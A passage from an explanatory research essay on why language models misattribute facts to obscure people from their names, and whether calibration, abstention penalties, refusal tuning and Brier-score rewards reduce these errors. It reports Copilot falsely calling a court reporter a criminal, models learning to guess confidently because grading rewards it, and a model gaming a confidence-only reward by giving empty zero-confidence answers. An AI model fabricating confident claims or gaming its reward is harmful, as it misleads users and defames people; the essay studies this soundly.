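Blanking keywords shows that an association affects an answer, but not where the association came from. Tong and colleagues therefore invented 50 pairs of people and trained three small models on 40 sentences about each person. Some sentences linked the person to one of two invented institutions. In the balanced version, each institution appeared in two of a person's sentences. In the most unbalanced version, one appeared in 28 and the other in two, and the researchers swapped the institutions for the other person in the pair.

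The test questions gave the model both biographies. Both mentioned the same institution, so only the other facts in the question could determine the right answer. The researchers compared the model's preference when it had read about the shared institution more often with the wrong person and when it had read about it more often with the right person. The slope is how much the difference between those two preferences changes as the imbalance in what the model had read goes from none to its maximum.

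| Model | Difference, balanced training | Difference, most unbalanced training | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.028 | 0.232 | 0.221 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.002 | 0.064 | 0.054 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 0.013 | 0.564 | 0.531 |

Each figure is an average of three training runs, and the slope was positive in all nine runs. Nothing else about the training had changed, so the extra exposure must have caused the shift. The size of the shift varied greatly between models. At the maximum imbalance, changing the institution multiplied the wrong name's relative probability per token by about 1.8 in Ministral but by only 1.07 in Llama.

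Tong and colleagues adjusted the last few layers of already trained models in two passes through the sentences, which may not resemble pretraining on trillions of words. They reported shifts in preference, and a shift of 7% would rarely change which person a model names.

### A law of overshadowing

*The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* gives a formula for how errors grow with this kind of imbalance. The researchers trained models from scratch on made-up sequences of tokens, in which a common pattern and a rare one shared most of their tokens and differed in a short distinguishing part. An error meant completing the rare pattern with the ending of the common one. They varied the ratio of common to rare examples, P, from 2:1 to 100:1 and found that

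R = α log(P / P₀)

where R is the rate of such errors divided by the rate at which the model completes the common pattern correctly, and α and P₀ are constants fitted to the data. Each multiplication of the ratio by the same factor adds the same amount to R. If R rose from 0.2 to 0.3 as the ratio went from 2:1 to 10:1, it should reach 0.4 at 50:1. The line has to flatten eventually, because a model can't make errors more than 100% of the time.

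R rose in the same way with model size and with the relative length of the shared part. In one of the paper's examples, a model asked to complete "A famous singer in North Korea is" named Kim Jong Un, the country's leader. The prompt has seven words and only "singer" rules him out, so the relative length is 7. If the prompt had 14 words and still only one that ruled him out, the relative length would double and R would rise by a fixed amount. The researchers also used the formulas from their artificial data to predict the errors of models before training them on invented facts in ordinary English. The predictions were off by 8% on average.

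Predicting an answer about a real person is harder, because it requires first deciding which patterns compete. In the Ceccaldi example, most French film actors speak French, so "French film actor" might overshadow the surname and lead the model to the correct answer. But the surname might instead overshadow "French film actor", since most people with Italian-sounding names speak Italian, and the model would answer "Italian". Without counts from the training text, the law is compatible with either answer.

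### A court reporter and the crimes he covered

In 2024 the German journalist Martin Bernklau looked himself up in Microsoft's Copilot, which falsely described him as a child molester, an escapee from a psychiatric institution and a man who cheated widows. He described the experience to Australia's ABC Radio National (Kelsey-Sugg and Carrick, *AI hallucinations caused artificial intelligence to falsely describe these people as criminals*, 2024). According to Heise's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester*, the descriptions were of defendants in cases Bernklau had covered.

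Copilot seems to have made this error because Bernklau's name often appeared in articles about crimes. A stereotype would not explain it, since court reporters are not typically criminals and a name like Bernklau suggests, at most, that its bearer speaks German. The error reflects what texts mention near his name rather than what is typical of a group he belongs to.

The case is an illustration, not a controlled test. The Decoder's *Microsoft's Copilot falsely accuses court reporter of crimes he covered* reports that Copilot's answers linked to web pages, most of them unrelated to the claims. Copilot may therefore have confused Bernklau with the defendants while processing search results, without having stored anything about him.

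The keyword and exposure experiments both measure associations with particular people. In the exposure experiment, the models were shown one invented person's connection with an institution more often, but nothing about what people of that kind are usually like. ScientistQA shows only that models sometimes fail to apply a decisive fact, not what they follow instead. It resembles the Linda problem, in which a description that fits well can also outweigh a point of logic, but its descriptions suggest an individual, such as Einstein, while Linda's suggests a type of person.

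The overshadowing research doesn't separate errors based on an association with one person from errors based on a stereotype about a group. The Kim Jong Un error reflects an association between one man and a country. When asked for outstanding male nurses, OLMo-7B included a woman in its list, which looks more like a stereotype about nurses. The formula doesn't distinguish these errors because it is based on how often patterns occur, regardless of whether they describe a person or a group.

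### From known scientists to obscure people

Everyone in ScientistQA has a Wikipedia page and a profile detailed enough to match with someone else's. The test's most interesting errors occur when a model knows a fact but fails to use it, and models often lack such facts about obscure people. Tong and colleagues used extra probes and repeated answers to sort Llama's errors by apparent cause. Even on ScientistQA, they attributed 43% of errors to missing knowledge and 35% to a distracting association. On the trivia questions of TriviaQA, they attributed only 11% to distraction. These shares are rough because the sorting rules differed between tests, but distraction is likely to explain a still smaller share of errors about people whom the training text barely mentions. Cheang and colleagues also found that errors that depended strongly on the subject's name were rare for the least popular people.

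There are exceptions. Bernklau was not famous, but a person can be strongly associated with one subject if most of the little written about them concerns it. Court reporters, lawyers and judges are obvious examples. An obscure person can also share a name with a famous one, as the invented Nina Schopenhauer did.

Models made almost no errors when the prompt contained both profiles. This is probably the result that generalises best, because it depends on reading rather than memory, and it suggests that recent models would usually follow a stated fact about an unknown person. But ScientistQA didn't deliberately pair such facts with names that suggest the opposite, and the older summarising model BART gave people the wrong nationality when name and fact conflicted in this way.

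Researchers could also apply the keyword-blanking method to names. In a sentence about the French film actor Daniel Ceccaldi, they could blank the surname and measure how much the odds of "French" over "Italian" change. With the invented figures used earlier, an Italian-sounding name is 16 times as common among Italian speakers, so blanking it should multiply those odds by about 16. A much larger change would mean that the model gives the name too much weight. Blanking "French film" instead would show how much weight the model gives to the population he comes from.

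## Whether training for calibration or abstention reduces these errors

Developers can respond to errors about obscure people by training a model to report its confidence accurately, to decline to answer when it is unsure, or to guess better. A model can improve at one of these without improving at the others. Experiments show large improvements in how accurately models report their confidence, and models that decline more questions make far fewer errors. But training a model to do either doesn't necessarily change what it infers from a name.

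### Honest confidence and wrong answers

In the earlier example of 1,000 people who share a surname, a model that always names country A with 70% confidence is calibrated but still wrong about the 300 people from country B. If it had previously claimed 99% confidence, training could lower that figure to 70% without changing any of its answers. The lower figure helps a journalist who checks any answer below 90% confidence before printing it, but not someone who sees only "country A".

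The model is perfectly calibrated overall but misjudges everyone from country B. Training on confidence cannot fix this, because nothing in the question distinguishes them.

In other cases the question contains a useful cue and the model ignores it. Suppose a model answers "Italian" for 900 people with Italian-sounding names, always with 80% confidence. It is right about 720 of the first 800. The questions identify the other 100 as French film actors, and the model is wrong about all of them. Since 720 is 80% of 900, the model is calibrated overall, and only a separate check on the French film actors would reveal the problem.

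The usual measure, expected calibration error, would not detect this problem. It groups answers by stated confidence and compares the average confidence in each group with the share of right answers, so here it would be zero. The Brier score is more sensitive. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model in the example scores 0.16, where lower is better. If it gave the first 800 answers 90% confidence and the last 100 answers 0%, it would score 0.08, while its calibration error would still be zero. Training on the Brier score therefore rewards a model for using the words "French film actor" when setting its confidence, provided the training questions include enough such people.

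A model can be calibrated and still be useless. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence has no calibration error. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) produced something close to this in *Beyond Binary Rewards* when they rewarded a model only for accurate confidence. The model learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, and its accuracy fell to zero.

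### A penalty for wrong answers

In their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues proposed a scoring rule that makes it worthwhile to decline, with the rule stated in the question itself. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs

t / (1 − t)

points, where t is the confidence above which the model should answer. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

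p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. With t at 0.75, a wrong answer costs three points. (The 2025 paper prints two, but the 2026 version has the correct figure.) A guess with a 70% chance of being right then scores 0.70 − 0.30 × 3 = −0.2 on average, so the model should decline. A 90% guess scores +0.6, so the model should answer.

The table applies the rule to guesses from earlier examples.

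| Guess | Chance of being right | Score at t = 0.5 | Score at t = 0.75 | Score at t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random birthday | 0.3% | −0.99 | −2.99 | −8.97 |
| French, for a French film actor with an Italian-sounding name | 54% | +0.08 | −0.84 | −3.60 |
| Country A, from the shared surname | 70% | +0.40 | −0.20 | −2.00 |
| Birthplace, from a surname that predicts it strongly | 90% | +0.80 | +0.60 | 0.00 |

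The rule removes weak name-based guesses and keeps strong ones. It treats a remembered fact the same as a guess that is equally likely to be right. At t = 0.75, a model would still name a stranger's birthplace from a surname that predicts it nine times in ten.

The abstention threshold t affects who bears the remaining errors. Suppose a model guesses people's countries from their surnames, and is asked about 1,000 people whose surname predicts their country 70% of the time and 1,000 whose surname predicts it 90% of the time. If it always answers, it makes 400 errors. If it answers only when its confidence is at least 0.75, it declines every question about the first group, which cuts the errors to 100 but also loses 700 right answers. The model is still wrong about everyone whose surname strongly suggests another country.

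The rule also depends on accurate probabilities. In the Ceccaldi example, "Italian" has a 46% chance of being right, but a model that exaggerates the evidence from the name, with θ at 0.5, estimates 88%. At t = 0.75 it would answer "Italian" and lose 1.16 points on average. Applying the penalty during training would push the model towards declining, but again only if the training included people like Ceccaldi. Stating the penalty in the prompt can't correct the model's wrong probabilities.

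### Refusal tuning and default answers

Refusal tuning teaches a model to decline by example. In *R-Tuning* (2023), Zhang, Diao and colleagues did this in three steps:

1. They asked the model each training question and compared its answer with the right one.
2. They labelled the questions it had answered correctly as ones it was sure about, and the rest as ones it was unsure about.
3. They trained the model on the questions with these labels, so that it learned to express certainty or uncertainty.

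*ConfQA* (2025) trains a model to keep its answer when that answer is right and otherwise to say it is unsure. It also adds an instruction to answer only if confident. The paper reports that with the instruction, hallucination fell from between 20% and 40% to under 5% on several tests. Without it, the rate was still between 15% and 25%, so the wording of the prompt accounts for a good part of the effect.

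Both methods label a question as known if the model answers it correctly, even if the model guessed the answer from a name. A guess of "French" for Jean Marais gets the question labeled as known, while the same sort of guess about Ceccaldi gets it labeled as unknown. If seven in ten guesses from names are right, seven in ten of these examples teach the model to answer. This may be one reason why refusal training worked less well as surnames became more predictive in the experiment with artificial surnames.

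Fine-tuning trains a model further on a smaller set of examples, some of which concern things the model hasn't learned about. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found that a model's wrong answers to unfamiliar questions tend to resemble the answers in these unfamiliar examples. If the examples pair obscure people with specific facts, the model learns to give a specific fact whenever a name is unfamiliar. Changing those answers to "I don't know" teaches the model to say that instead.

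The finding suggests another source of the famous-answer default. If most of the unfamiliar actors in the fine-tuning examples were American, a model might answer "American" for any actor it didn't recognise, whatever the name. That error would come from the examples rather than from a judgment about which nationality the name is typical of. Developers choose the examples, so they should be able to remove the error fairly easily.

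### Rewards for honest confidence

Reinforcement learning has a model try out answers and makes the better-scoring ones more likely. The usual score is one for a right answer and zero for a wrong one, so a confident bluff costs no more than an admission of ignorance. *KnowRL* (2025) adds a reward for reasoning whose factual claims agree with an outside source of knowledge. Damani and colleagues instead had the model state its confidence after each answer and added a Brier term to the reward:

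R = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the stated confidence between 0 and 1. At a confidence of 0.7, a right answer scores 0.91 and a wrong one scores -0.49.

If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states p as its confidence, its average reward is p². For the people with the shared surname, naming country A with 70% confidence earns an average of 0.49. Naming country A with 100% confidence earns 0.40, and naming country B with an accurate confidence of 30% earns 0.09. The average reward is therefore highest when the model gives the most likely answer and states the actual probability that it is right.

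The reward also never favours declining to answer, because p² is above zero whenever an answer has any chance of being right. Even a random birthday scores slightly higher than no answer, so the method corrects the model's confidence in a name-based guess but doesn't stop it from guessing.

Other scoring rules can lead a model to stop trying to answer correctly. Damani and colleagues also tried the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident errors much more heavily than the Brier score does. Under its formula (with natural logarithms), a guess with honestly stated confidence and less than about a 65% chance of being right scores lower on average than a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence. In a simple task of predicting the next draw from five options, a model trained this way gave an invalid answer almost every time, while one trained with the Brier term got 34.4% right.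 On ordinary questions, the logarithmic version was only slightly less accurate than the Brier version.

The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which asks about a set of supplied paragraphs. The researchers removed some or all of the relevant paragraphs from many questions, so that low confidence would be justified. They then tested the model on other question sets. The table's last column gives the probability that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance.

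| Test and reward | Right | Calibration error | Right answers ranked above wrong ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA, with Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| TriviaQA, correctness only | 62.2% | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| TriviaQA, with Brier term | 60.8% | 0.06 | 0.73 |
| SimpleQA, correctness only | 12.4% | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| SimpleQA, with Brier term | 12.1% | 0.34 | 0.60 |

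Adding a Brier term to the training hardly changed the share of right answers on any of the three benchmarks. On SimpleQA, which has the most obscure questions, the versions trained with and without the term both failed on about 88% of questions. When the model was trained only on correctness, its expressed confidence was almost total throughout, and the Brier term greatly reduced it.

Its confidence estimates on SimpleQA were still poor. Its calibration error was 0.34 and its accuracy was 12%, which implies an average confidence of about 46% if it was overconfident across the range. Its Brier score was 0.24, worse than the score of about 0.11 it would have received by stating 12% confidence for every answer. Its confidence also distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than on TriviaQA. Using the stated confidence to discard errors would have discarded many right answers too.

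A low calibration error on SimpleQA wouldn't be enough to show that calibration training reduces these errors. Damani and colleagues trained a second model to estimate whether the first one's answers were right, and one version had a calibration error of only 0.06 on SimpleQA. But its Brier score of 0.11 was no better than if it had given every answer a 12% chance of being right. On TriviaQA, where most answers were right, its calibration error was 0.37.

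One SimpleQA question is who won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018. The correct answer is Annick Bricaud. The original model answered Lisa Levin with 95% confidence, and the version trained on correctness answered Laurence C. Smith with 100%. The version trained with the Brier term answered "Dr. David W. Schiedek" with 25% confidence and described him as not a well-known oceanographer. All three answers are wrong, but a reader would be much less likely to rely on the last.

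Another example resembles the Ceccaldi question. The researchers asked for the nationality of the film actor Jacques Sernas and removed every paragraph that gave it. The model trained with the Brier term wrote that Sernas had appeared in French and Italian films and might be either, then answered "French". The reference answer is "Lithuanian-born French", so the guess was partly right. Its stated reasoning relied on the films he had worked in, which are evidence about the relevant population, rather than on the sound of his name. One example can't show that the training caused this, but this kind of reasoning would help with an actor whose name is misleading.

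The reward affected calibration more than asking the model to reflect on its uncertainty did. Telling the version trained on correctness to analyse its doubts reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The version trained with the Brier term had an error of 0.09 even without the analysis. On unfamiliar question sets, however, it sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers in separate attempts. For example, a model might say that an actor's native language is French with 70% confidence in one attempt and Italian with 60% confidence in another.

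The researchers compared their method with a reward for abstention, which gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.5 for declining. This is equivalent to the threshold rule with t at 0.5. The model trained this way had a calibration error of 0.31 on HotpotQA, ten times that of the Brier version. But the researchers told it never to decline during the test, because they needed a confidence figure for every question. The comparison therefore shows that training a model to decline does little to help it state its confidence accurately, but it doesn't measure how many errors declining would have prevented.

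Well-calibrated confidence can help improve a model's guesses. Damani and colleagues had a model answer a question many times and weighted each answer by its stated confidence. The winning answer was right more often than with a simple majority vote. This should help when a model's errors vary between attempts, but not when the name leads it to the same wrong answer, such as "Italian", every time.

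### The cost of declining

A model that declines more questions will decline some it would have got right. Kalai and colleagues measured this with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA. Without an instruction to guess, the model answered 16.0% of the questions correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and gave no answer to the other 63.2%. When they told it to guess, it got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong. Guessing added 5.8 points of right answers and 55.9 points of wrong ones, so the model could have correctly answered only about one in eleven of the questions it had declined.

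An accuracy ranking doesn't show how often models give wrong answers instead of abstaining. OpenAI's older o4-mini scored 20.6%, compared with 16.0% for GPT-5-mini under the same conditions, but it answered 76.8% of the questions incorrectly. When both models were told to guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate.

The same researchers tested a way to make four stronger models decline to answer without further training. Each model answered a SimpleQA question twice and judged whether its answers agreed. If they didn't, the system replied "I don't know". The figures below are calculated from the published scores, so they may be off by a point.

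| Model | Right, before and after | Wrong, before and after | No answer, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71%, 61% | 28%, 9% | 1%, 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49%, 42% | 44%, 14% | 7%, 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49%, 36% | 47%, 15% | 4%, 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37%, 34% | 30%, 20% | 33%, 46% |

The check prevented about two to four errors for each right answer it removed. That is an improvement if an error is as bad as a right answer is good, but a developer who reports only accuracy would see every model's score fall.

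The check will probably work less well for name-based guesses than these averages suggest. If a model draws its answers at random from accurate probabilities, two guesses at a stranger's birthday agree about 0.3% of the time, but two guesses at the country of someone with the shared surname agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). A model that always gives the most likely country would pass the check every time and still make all 300 errors. Agreement between answers shows that a model strongly prefers one answer, but that preference can come from a stereotype as easily as from a memorized fact.

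Telling the models how errors would be scored also helped. With a penalty of one point, GPT-5's average score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 when the question included the scoring rule, and Grok 4's rose from 0.02 to 0.22. But at penalties of three and nine points, all four models scored below zero without the consistency check, which is worse than if they had declined every question. A negative score at a penalty of three means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right, even though the instructions made 75% the break-even point.

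Newer models differ just as much in how readily they answer. In the AA-Omniscience v1.1 results described earlier, Claude Fable 5.1 scores higher than Gemini 4 Carbon when errors carry no penalty. With a penalty of three points per error, Claude Fable 5.1 would score about 2 per 100 questions and Gemini 4 Carbon about 44. The choice of penalty can therefore change which model looks best, but these differences don't measure needless refusals, since the two models may have learned different facts.

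### No breakdown by rarity or by name

Damani and colleagues report results by question set, and Kalai and colleagues report results for SimpleQA as a whole. Neither separates rare people from well-known ones or typical names from misleading ones. The contrast between TriviaQA and SimpleQA suggests that calibration is harder on obscure facts, but the two sets also differ in other ways, including how the questions were chosen and worded.

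A straightforward experiment could fill this gap. Researchers could choose people with similar numbers of page views, half with names typical of their country and half with names typical of another, and test a model on them before and after training. For each half, they would record right answers, wrong answers, refusals and stated confidence. If the training mainly removed weak guesses, errors would fall most for people with ambiguous names and least for people whose names strongly suggest the wrong country. If it taught the model to weigh other evidence, right answers about people with misleading names should also increase.

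### The argument that hallucinations are guesses

In *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander argues that language models make things up because training rewards right guesses and doesn't punish wrong ones, so they learn to always guess. He compares them to pupils in an exam. A pupil who doesn't know who invented the cotton gin loses nothing by writing "Thomas Edison", which is the right answer to perhaps one such question in ten. Embarrassment keeps most pupils from making wilder guesses, but models have no such restraint. Alexander says companies then have to train them out of the habit.

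Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave some, but under its scoring guide an honest refusal could still score below a helpful answer with factual errors. Developers who use such scores to choose between models will tend to choose the ones that guess. Some exams discourage guessing by deducting marks for wrong answers. The older American SAT and several Indian entrance exams did this, and one reader of Astral Codex Ten who sets zoology exams deducts 0.3 points for each wrong answer. With that penalty, guessing is worthwhile only above a 23% chance of being right.

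Alexander's account of the first stage of training is less accurate. As another reader objected, a model in pretraining doesn't pick one word. It assigns probabilities to possible next words, and the penalty is larger the lower the probability it gave to the actual word. If "Smith" follows "Mr." 1% of the time, a model does best by giving it a probability of 1%, and a probability near 100% would bring a heavy penalty. GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were accordingly well calibrated after pretraining, and less so after reinforcement learning. Wrong guesses go unpenalized mainly in later training and testing, where a grader marks a single answer as right or wrong.

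Alexander also says that features linked to deception are active inside a model when it hallucinates, and concludes that the model is aware its answer is probably wrong. Some readers doubted this. One pointed out that brain scans can differ between true and false memories even when people are equally convinced of both, so an internal difference doesn't establish awareness. That reader preferred the term "confabulation", which means producing false memories without intending to deceive. The same doubt applies to the features for unknown entities in Gemma 2. They affect whether the model declines to answer, but a signal can affect behaviour without being a judgment that an answer is false.

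A model can also give a false answer when it has stored the correct one. Readers noted that a model often corrects itself when someone repeats the question, which fits the finding that models store many facts they fail to recall.

For stereotypes, the main limitation is that a reward for guessing explains why a model answers but not which answer it chooses. To gain as many marks as possible, Alexander's pupil would weigh what a name suggests against the base rate. Asked the nationality of French film actors with Italian-sounding names, the pupil would write "French", because "Italian" would earn fewer marks. If a model still answers "Italian" when the question mentions French film, the incentive to guess can't be the whole explanation. Given enough such questions, training that rewards only right answers would even work against that error, though it would also encourage the model to guess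 about everyone.
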